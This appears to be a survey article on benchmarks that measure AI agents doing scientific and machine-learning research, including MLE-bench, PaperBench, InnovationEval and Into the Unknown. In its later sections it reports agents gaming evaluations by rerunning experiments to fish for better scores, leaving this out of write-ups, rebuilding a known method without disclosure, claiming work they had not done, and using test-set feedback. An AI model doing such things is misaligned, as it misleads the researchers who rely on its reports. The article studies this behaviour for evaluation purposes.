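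Success on the difficult problems was also less consistent. Anthropic ran each model five times on every problem. Of the human-solvable problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five attempts. Of the difficult problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% in four or five attempts and another 44% in only one or two. Some of these rare successes may be lucky guesses, especially when a question has few plausible answers, such as which organ a sample came from.

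Problems that neither people nor models have solved may be impossible. The notebooks show that the signal exists, but not that anyone could find it without already knowing the answer.

Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) gives more recent scores. On 5 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% at about an eighth of the cost per question. Each score is an average over three runs. Vals AI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 79.3% with 56 failed attempts. This implies 270 attempts in total, so Vals AI must have used 90 questions instead of 99, and its results are not strictly comparable with Anthropic's. Vals AI also counts an attempt as a failure if a biology safety filter blocks it. When models got a question wrong, they usually gave a confident answer.

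### BioAgent Bench

Confident errors are especially dangerous when the data are bad. In *BioAgent Bench*, Fa, Čuljak and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would notice bad data. Their benchmark has ten bioinformatics pipelines, chains of programs that turn raw data into a final table. Claude Opus 4.5 completed every step of all ten, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90% of the steps. These figures measure completion more than accuracy, because the language model that graded the runs was instructed to prioritize evidence of a finished pipeline over correct numbers.

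The researchers then made the tasks harder for GPT-5.2 in three ways. In the first, they corrupted an input file. The agent detected the corruption in seven of the ten tasks, but in at least four of those it continued anyway, sometimes by looking for other data. In a task on cystic fibrosis, it did not detect that the sample information had been scrambled, and it produced a wrong result.

In the second, they added a decoy file that the agent should have ignored. The agent used the decoy in two tasks. In one, it loaded every file with a certain ending and so included the wrong organism.

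In the third, Fa and colleagues padded the instructions with relevant but unnecessary text. Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average. It fell from 100% to zero in three tasks, because the agent kept restating the task and then stopped, but rose by 75 points in another. The averages are rough because each task was attempted only once under each condition, but the failures are clear.

Even with clean data, the results varied from run to run. Fa and colleagues repeated nine of the tasks four times and compared the resulting lists, such as lists of genes, with the Jaccard index:

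items on both lists ÷ items on either list.

The average was 0.43, which is about the score of two 100-gene lists that share 60 genes. Some of this variation reflects legitimate choices that human analysts also make differently. Still, a scientist who runs the agent once could follow up genes that a second run would have left out.

### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench released a broader test, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, in late August 2026. Its 70 tasks come from researchers' own work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. One task is to use satellite images to classify how lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drain. Contributors proposed 920 tasks. Reviewers approved 464 for development but accepted only 70 finished tasks. A task had to be scientifically realistic, possible to check automatically and too hard for the best current models to solve easily.

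At launch, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 30.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 22.4%. Within weeks those scores were out of date. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* gives these results for the same 70 tasks, with three attempts at each:

| Model | Released | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 40.0% |
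| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 63.3% |

Astra did best in the mathematical and Earth sciences, where it solved about 80% of the tasks. It solved just under 60% in the life and physical sciences. The whole evaluation cost about $5,000, or $24 per attempt. Opus 5's evaluation had cost $7,000, and its success rate was less than half of Astra's.

The way reviewers chose the tasks may exaggerate the jump from 30% to 68%, because they calibrated the test against Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose two equally good models each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and their failures are unrelated. If reviewers keep only the tasks that the first model fails, it will score zero and the second will still score 50%. Astra came out after the selection and may have benefited in this way.

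But selection probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Kimi K3, which reviewers had not used for calibration, solved only 7.1% of the tasks, so they were hard for other models too. The improvement from Opus 5 to Astra is probably mostly real, but the 30% starting point was partly the designers' choice. The team plans to calibrate each new release against the best current models, so opening scores will probably be low again, however capable those models are.

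## Engineering and replication tests: MLE-bench and PaperBench

In data-analysis tests, agents mostly apply existing methods to a dataset. AI researchers also have to build and train new models, and OpenAI designed two benchmarks for that work. In MLE-bench (October 2024), agents attempt past machine-learning competitions, and the evaluators check whether the agents would have won a medal. In PaperBench (April 2025), agents try to reproduce published research from scratch, and a language model grades the attempt.

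### How MLE-bench awards medals

Entrants in a Kaggle competition get a dataset and a task, such as finding cancer in images of tissue. They train a model and upload its predictions for a test set. Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, screened 586 of them by hand and kept 75 for MLE-bench. They estimate that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding the time to train the model. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the last 15 more than ten.

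An agent normally has 24 hours for each competition and a computer with one graphics processor. It has to train a model instead of writing down predictions from memory, and it may not look at other people's solutions online. A checking tool confirms that its file is valid but does not reveal the score. The evaluators then compare the final score with the competition's old leaderboard. The main result is the medal rate, the share of attempts good enough for at least bronze under these rules:

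| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 earn gold, the top 100 at least silver and the top 200 at least bronze. An agent has to beat 90% of the teams to win a medal in a competition of that size, but only 60% in one with 50 teams.

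A medal cut-off can also hide good work. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of machine-learning experiments, describes a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, in which 150 teams had a perfect score of 1. An agent that scores 0.99996 does better than about 88% of the teams but wins no medal. The same paper compares two versions of an agent over 51 attempts. One won six golds and the other won three, but the version with three had the higher average position because it produced valid entries more often.

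### Old leaderboards as a human baseline

Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview averaged seven gold medals on MLE-bench in 2024. Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title, but they explain that the result does not make the model a Grandmaster, because some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals and many took place before today's methods existed. An agent can now download a model far better than anything the original entrants had.

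Competition winners often explain their solutions in public, so a language model may have learned them in training. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to make them harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o was not reproducing memorised solutions, but we can infer little from it about models trained since then. Several newer agents also search the web for methods while they work.

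Other differences favoured people. Competitors often had weeks or months, and could usually submit up to five entries a day and see how each scored on part of the test data. The test data may also differ, because Kaggle often keeps the original answers secret. Chan and colleagues therefore usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. They checked that sample entries scored similarly on both sets, but a small difference can decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

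The medal rate also has no direct human equivalent. Only nine people had won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions, and they chose which ones to enter. Nobody has measured how many medals a good engineer would win in MLE-bench's 75 competitions with 24 hours for each. A medal rate of 70% therefore shows that an agent beats strong past entries in most of the competitions, but not how it compares with an engineer working today under the same conditions.

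### From 17% to more than 70%

The highest medal rate at launch was 16.9%, achieved by o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds, which tended to stop early. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its rate to 11.8%. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, apparently because the agent never tried to use it.

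With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of competitions. If every competition had been equally hard for it, eight independent attempts would have raised that share to about 77%. As in other tests, extra attempts helped mainly on tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

Since then the record has risen about fourfold. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports 70.2% for an agent of that name, averaged over three runs. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, describe an agent that first lists what might be limiting its score and then tests a fix for each suspected problem. It reached 70.7% in 24 hours, level with the best earlier result they found, and 76.0% in 48 hours. The table lists some of the intermediate results.

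| Date | Agent | Language model | Time limit | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 hours | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray (known leakage) | Four models combined | 24 hours | 77.8% |
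| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 hours | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The two Pro² Agent results, 57 and 53 medals, come from one run each. Some of the difference could be luck, since repeated runs of agents like MLEvolve typically differ by two or three percentage points.

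Better models and better scaffolds both contributed to the rise. R&D-Agent won medals in 22.4% of attempts with o1-preview, about five percentage points more than AIDE with the same model, and in 35.1% with GPT-5, in half the time. Some of the later gains probably came more from scaffolds than from models. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, won medals in 68.2% of the 22 easiest competitions with GPT-5.5. The paper's own system, AiScientist (not Sakana AI's AI Scientist), reached 81.8% with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

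Hardware varied too, from a single older graphics processor to two much faster H100s. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard because teams run the test under different conventions. This caution is sensible for gaps of a few points, but the varying conventions cannot explain a rise from 17% to 70%.

Newer agents are also far more consistent than o1-preview was. Over three runs, ScienceFlow won a medal at least once in 54 of the 75 competitions (72.0%), barely above its average of 70.2%. It therefore wins nearly the same competitions every time, and more runs would add little. The other 21 may be too hard for it, or some of the tasks may be faulty, as with BixBench.

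### Leaked answers and feedback from the test

Disarray's 77.8% is the highest published medal rate. LoongFlow came second in February 2026 with 62.7%, but the leaderboard marked both as using known leakage. The best unmarked entries at that time scored 61.3%.

Some of the leakage is in the task files. In at least four of the 75 competitions, a supporting file or data field reveals the test answers, so an agent that notices can get a perfect or nearly perfect score without a good model. Four competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points, so even if Disarray won all four this way and the unmarked agents won none, these leaks would explain only about a third of its 16-point lead.

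Feedback from the hidden test is probably more important. An agent is supposed to judge its attempts on data it has set aside. If it instead grades hundreds of models against the real test answers and keeps the best one, luck inflates its score. The agent also gets help that the original entrants didn't have. When hundredwz submitted LoongFlow's results to the leaderboard, another user objected that the agent had graded its file against the true answers in every round. Disarray's developers reported their own use of test feedback.

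The leaderboard later moved both entries to a separate table, but a GitHub user who read the published code found that two other, unmarked agents also used test feedback. One used it to guide its search, although its developers said they relied only on separate validation data, and the other used it to decide when to stop. Only 15 of the 28 entries on the main table, including MLEvolve, came with complete code. The same user found no test feedback in MLEvolve, so its 61.3% is more trustworthy than most scores.

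OpenAI has put off repairing the faulty competitions because changes would invalidate existing entries. It plans to release the repairs together in a second version, which does not appear to be out yet. It had also paused new submissions by May 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026). This submission reports that an agent called Orze won medals in 20 of 22 competitions, but only 21 of these are on the official list of the 22 easiest. The submission leaves out the official competition on New York taxi fares, in which Orze won no medal because of what its developers call a grading fault. It substitutes a competition in which medals are easier to win, and in which Orze won gold. On the official list, the count would be 19 of 22, or 86.4%.

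### Medical imaging as a test of transfer

A high medal rate could reflect general engineering skill or familiarity with Kaggle. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tested this with 20 challenges from medical-imaging competitions hosted outside Kaggle. The tasks included outlining stroke damage in brain scans and detecting diseased teeth in X-rays. AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, all using GPT-5, ran for 24 hours per challenge. Most entries ranked at the 0th percentile, and the agents' average percentiles were 9.1, 4.5 and 12.2, respectively.

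These figures sound worse than they are, because Kenia and colleagues compared the agents only with the ten best human entries in each challenge, or fewer where ten were not available. With ten human entries, the percentile is

1 − (rank − 1) ÷ 10,

so an agent that finishes eleventh is at the 0th percentile. In an MLE-bench competition with 200 teams, eleventh place would win silver. Nobody can therefore set R&D-Agent's 12th percentile beside its 35% medal rate and call the difference a failure to transfer.

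The raw scores are stronger evidence. Entries for the stroke scans were scored from 0 to 1 on how well their outlines overlapped with the correct ones. The best human entry scored 0.79, while the three agents scored 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02. The agents often mishandled three-dimensional scans and very large images, and typically used only 10% to 20% of the graphics processor's memory. They did fairly well in a challenge on the quality of CT images, where R&D-Agent reached the 50th percentile. That was the only challenge that required just a single table of predictions. The others also required predictions saved as separate files, so some of the failures may have come from unfamiliar formats.

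Kenia and colleagues also gave the agents the winners' reports on ten of MLE-bench's medical competitions. Some scores rose and others fell, but most stayed far below the human level, so knowing the winning method was evidently not enough to carry it out. The task files for one of these competitions, on kidney tissue, leak the answers, but every agent scored close to zero, apparently without finding the leak.

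Extra time gave mixed results. On only four of the challenges, R&D-Agent's average rose from the 25th percentile with one day to the 33rd with three. ML-Master also improved, from 0 to 14.5, while AIDE fell from about 16 to 6.

Kenia and colleagues conclude that the choice of language model matters much less than the agents' lack of medical engineering skill, but their results partly contradict this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5, ML-Master's score on the stroke scans rose from 0.00 to 0.65. The new score still ranked only at the 25th percentile, but the outlines went from useless to fairly good. The July 2026 version of the paper draws on the same older agents, so it is weak evidence about what the agents of late 2026 can do.

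### How PaperBench grades a replication

In PaperBench, the agent has to work out what to build from a research paper, whereas a Kaggle competition specifies what to predict and how the score will be calculated. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not use their code. It has to write its own, along with a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators run this script on a fresh computer, so the agent cannot simply type in the published results.

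A rubric for each paper, written with one of the paper's authors, breaks the work into small items that the agent passes or fails. The agent never sees the rubric. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items in total. Some cover whether the code looks correct, some whether an experiment ran, and others whether the results match the paper.

The items form a tree, and each has a weight for its importance. Suppose a paper has a main finding with a weight of 3 and a minor one with a weight of 1. The agent's marks are as follows:

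| Finding | Item | Weight within the finding | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | The code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| Main | The experiment ran | 1 | Pass |
| Main | The results match | 2 | Fail |
| Minor | The code is correct | 1 | Pass |
| Minor | The results match | 1 | Pass |

The agent earns 2 of the 4 available points on the main finding, or 50%, and 100% on the minor one. Its replication score is

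(3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) ÷ 4 = 62.5%.

It passed four of the five items but did not reproduce the paper's main result. An agent could therefore average 50% without fully replicating any paper.

### The AI judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model does the grading instead. For each rubric item, the model reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files that seem most relevant, then marks a pass or a fail. Grading with OpenAI's o3-mini costs about $66 per paper.

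To check the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their marks with the judge's. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83, averaged over passes and fails, while random marking scored 0.49. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it gives a mark with how many of the items that deserve that mark receive it. The judge marked 83% of items correctly.

Errors on single items do not simply cancel out. Suppose the judge passes 83% of the items an agent has really completed and 17% of those it has not. An agent that has completed 20% of equally weighted items will on average score

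0.83 × 20% + 0.17 × 80% ≈ 30%.

An agent that has completed everything will score only 83%. Such a judge scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low, which makes the difference between them look smaller. Its real error rates may be less balanced than this, and they may change when it grades a newer agent whose code is longer or more polished.

### Agents and PhD students on the same papers

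In the main launch test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 21.0% over all 20 papers. Most of the other models often stopped early, with a message that they had finished or met a problem they could not solve. When Starace and colleagues used a scaffold that prevented early stopping, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. The agents' attempts were also small by research standards. Their scripts could run for up to 12 hours but took five and a half minutes on average.

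On the same three papers, people scored 41% and o1 scored 26.6%, a gap of about 15 points. Writers often compare the 41% with the 21% instead, as Chen, Chen and colleagues still did in April 2026, which gives a gap of 20 points. The three papers don't seem to have been unusually easy or hard, since o1 averaged 26.0% over all 20 when it had 36 hours.

Even the 15-point gap compares a selected human attempt at each paper with o1's average over all its attempts. Three people tried each paper, on topics they felt confident about, and after a week only the one who had made the most progress continued. The participants could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. The human result is a fair measure of what a well-chosen specialist could do with the tools of early 2025, but not of what a typical researcher, or someone working without AI, could do.

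How the scores changed over time may be more informative than the final gap. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour. People spent their early hours reading the paper and overtook o1 after about 24 hours of work.

### Later scores and reduced versions

The best evidence of progress on the full benchmark comes from Chen and colleagues, who developed AiScientist. They gave agents 24 hours per paper and used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

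| Agent | Date | Papers | Time | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2025 | 20 | 12 hours | o3-mini | 21.0% |
| o1, unable to stop early | April 2025 | 20 | 12 hours | o3-mini | 24.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 20 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 29.5% |
| AiScientist with GLM-5 | 2026 | 20 | 24 hours | GPT-5.4 | 33.7% |

This improvement is surprisingly small compared with the one on MLE-bench. GLM-5, a 2026 model, scored only 22.6% in the simple scaffold from the launch test. This may be because GPT-5.4 is a stricter judge than o3-mini, in which case the table understates the progress. Having GPT-5.4 regrade the 2025 attempts would test this.

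Scores also varied widely by subject. Codex averaged about 50% on the three papers about probabilistic methods, but only 10% on the four about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Such training is often slow and unstable, so an agent may run out of time before it can tell whether its code works.

Some listings give much higher scores, with 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. At least Kimi's score is more likely to come from an easier version of the test than from the full benchmark under similar conditions, because it is about twice the score of Codex with GPT-5.5.

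One such version is PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks correct and never runs it. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full test. From o1's results, Starace and colleagues derived a rough conversion:

full score ≈ 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 percentage points.

By this rule, 63.5% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 34% on the full benchmark, and 93.0% to about 47%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two scores were weakly correlated even for o1, the only model used to derive the formula. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reduced the test further, using a small selection of the Code-Dev papers and stopping the agents after an hour. A PaperBench score is therefore not comparable with the 21.0% from 2025, or with a rival developer's score, unless its version, judge and time limit are stated.

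OpenAI uses reduced versions of both tests in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI concludes that the model does not reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. Reducing a test saves money, since a single run of MLE-bench takes 1,800 hours of GPU time. But the choice of tasks can change the result more than a new model does. MLEvolve, for example, won medals in 80% of the easiest MLE-bench competitions and 42% of the hardest. A reduced test can still show whether one model is better than the last, as long as OpenAI keeps the tasks, scaffold and judge the same.

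## Tests of open-ended research

People set the goals in MLE-bench and PaperBench, but in open-ended research an agent has to choose its own hypotheses and methods and decide how much evidence is enough. Several studies published in 2026 tested agents on such work, with varying degrees of freedom. In some, the agent only had to find a better method for a task with a fixed scoring metric, while in others it received a research question and had to produce a paper.

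### Beating a known score

*REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports the highest scores. The test has 100 problems from active research in 23 domains. For each problem, the agent starts with a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The evaluators then compare the result with an established expert solution. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%.

Both agents overtook the experts within two hours on average, mostly by adapting or combining established methods, as much good human research does. But the comparison may favor the agents, because an agent with 12 hours can tune its solution to a single problem, while an expert's method may have been meant for many datasets.

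Agents had less time in *NatureBench*, which sets 90 machine-learning tasks from papers in *Nature* and related journals. Ten combinations of model and scaffold had four hours per task and no web search. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better, the agent's relative gain is

(agent's score − paper's score) ÷ paper's score.

An agent matches the paper if its gain over the paper's result is zero or more, and clearly surpasses it if the gain is above 10%. The highest match rate was 47.8% (43 tasks), and the highest rate of clearly surpassing the paper was 17.8% (16 tasks).

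The 10% margin is much harder to exceed on some measures than on others. If a paper reports an accuracy of 90%, an agent needs more than 99% to surpass it clearly. If the paper reports the same result as an error rate of 10%, anything below 9% is enough. The 17.8% therefore depends partly on which measures the papers used.

ResearchGym gives agents less to start from than REE does. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five prominent machine-learning papers and kept the datasets, scoring code and older methods, but removed the new method each paper had proposed. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to devise its own. It improved on the older methods in only one of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed an average of 26.5% of the sub-tasks. Yet in a single run it outperformed the human solution from a Spotlight paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2,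 each in its maker's own scaffold, were similarly unreliable.

Later models also struggled when they needed a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and neither could use the internet.

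Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would produce a higher score, and the transcripts show that they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

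Epoch AI then ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when given the full text of the paper. A shortage of ideas cannot be the only obstacle, because the agents also had trouble getting a known idea to work.

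### When every part has to hold

Agents get most parts of a study right much more often than they get every part right. In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, for example, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their own agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 40 language-processing projects. Each project specified the hypothesis, comparisons and measures, but the agent had to design and run the experiments. It satisfied 416 of the 507 required items (82%) but completed only four of the 40 projects.

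This is close to what the product rule for long chains of steps predicts. If a project has about 13 required items and the agent completes each with 82% probability, it will complete all of them in about 8% of projects, or three in 40. The agent often left out repeated runs or ablations (experiments that remove one component to see how much it contributed). Li and colleagues note that the best earlier agents had completed about 3% of these projects.

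*SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's conclusions follow from its own analysis. In each of 100 cases, an agent received prepared data and a scientific question. It could choose any defensible method, but had to produce a program, numerical results, a figure and a set of claims. Evaluators traced each claim back through the figure and the calculations to the data.

One case concerns the workload of food-delivery workers in extreme heat. The analysis produces an estimate and two confidence limits on a logarithmic scale, and the agent has to convert all three. An agent that converts only the estimate can still report the correct increase of 18.0% and get full marks from a grader who reads only the reported increase, even though the confidence limits in its results file and figure are wrong.

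To prevent this, Liu and colleagues give each claim the score of the weakest link in its chain of evidence. If the data handling scores 1, the calculation 0.5 and the figure 0.9, the claim scores 0.5, not the average of 0.8. Among 11 combinations of agent and model, the best result was 62.6% under partial credit and 18.0% when every required claim needed a complete chain of evidence.

The agents' claims agreed with their own results almost as often when those results were wrong (91.0%) as when they were right (91.8%). Consistent text, numbers and figures therefore do not show that an agent's study is correct.

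*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole project, from the literature review to the paper. The project was based on a published method for predicting a subject's movements from brain recordings, even when the recorded neurons change between sessions. It had ten required claims, each with an explicit criterion for success. Five of the nine systems tested were general coding agents, running on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The other four, including DeepScientist, added research skills or a research workflow to GPT-5.5.

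In the first of two rounds, systems reported success on up to eight claims, but none met more than four. Repeating an experiment rarely turned a failed claim into a successful one. All nine systems did worse at carrying out experiments than at planning them. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, earned about 75 points out of 100 for design and planning and 56 for the experiments. This is only one project, and language models did the grading, so the ranking of the systems matters less than the consistent gap between planning and execution.

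### Follow-up papers that nobody has written

The projects so far had known answers. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. About half are exploratory problems with no single score to improve, such as finding where a theory of plasma behaviour stops working.

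Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, the proposed direction and a full list of the conditions the new paper had to meet. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing. Six of the problems came with eight powerful graphics processors.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. The table shows the share of conditions each model met and how many of its 15 papers passed every honesty check, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs.

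| Model | Honesty conditions met | Research conditions met | Papers passing every honesty check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
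| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

In 90 papers, the text did not match the code. In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work that it had not done.

The agents did better than their score of zero out of 135 suggests, because a single missed condition fails a paper. In 128 cases the agent left out required files or records, such as a plan with a timestamp from before the experiments. A human scientist might well forget one of these too, though nobody has tried the test on people. But 83 of the papers also missed a scientific target. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the scientists' conditions for success, Astra met the standard in four of its 15 papers. Astra also judged all the papers, including its own, so its lead warrants some caution.

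The researchers read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a checking program based on the same incomplete list, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were finished. In 34 attempts, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway.

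### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents no list of conditions to meet. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. That paper's authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, while a conference reviewer may have only a few hours and no special knowledge of it.

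The study, published in August 2026, used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One is about whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when TabPFN's accuracy dropped on new data, but not in response to harmless changes. The agent could not use the correct answers for the new data.

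Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits, its own computer and web access. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach, helped set budgets they thought sufficient, and rejected both of the resulting papers.

| Criterion | Personality traits | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
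| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, sent drafts to online reviewing tools and collected the replies by email. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found and fixed the problem. People repaired a bug in OpenClaw, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for a more readable final draft.

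The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their findings more convincing. In five cases a subagent, a copy to which the main agent had delegated work, invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught the problem each time. In InnovationEval, by contrast, the agents inflated their scores. This may be because InnovationEval gave them a fixed score to inflate, but the models were also different.

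The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents ran into problems later, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to five weaknesses.

The agents had poor judgement about what a publishable study needs. They tested ambitious ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when the results were disappointing. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

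The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. They had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later found. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents needed a better experiment, but they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead.

Backtracking was a third weakness. The agent working on TabPFN tried six approaches, abandoned all of them within 14 hours and never changed direction again, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that TabPFN's internal workings could not provide a useful alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few methods does not show that every method will fail. The task required a paper and offered no way to give up, which may have pushed the agent towards a negative result.

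The agents used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its credit for the best reviewing tool.

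The papers did contain some useful material. In its TabPFN paper, the agent proposed a different alarm that uses only the model's predictions. On artificial data, the alarm beat two existing methods and scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On real data it scored 0.60, and the agent did not compare it with the existing methods.

#### A second model and the limits of the study

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol used a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way from Opus 4.8, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

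Two papers are a very small sample, and both needed the kind of originality that a leading conference expects. Agents might do better on more routine questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could easily turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but they are less likely to explain scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, especially as the agents' own reviewers also rejected the papers. Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews, and outsiders can read the TabPFN or personality work where the original paper is public.

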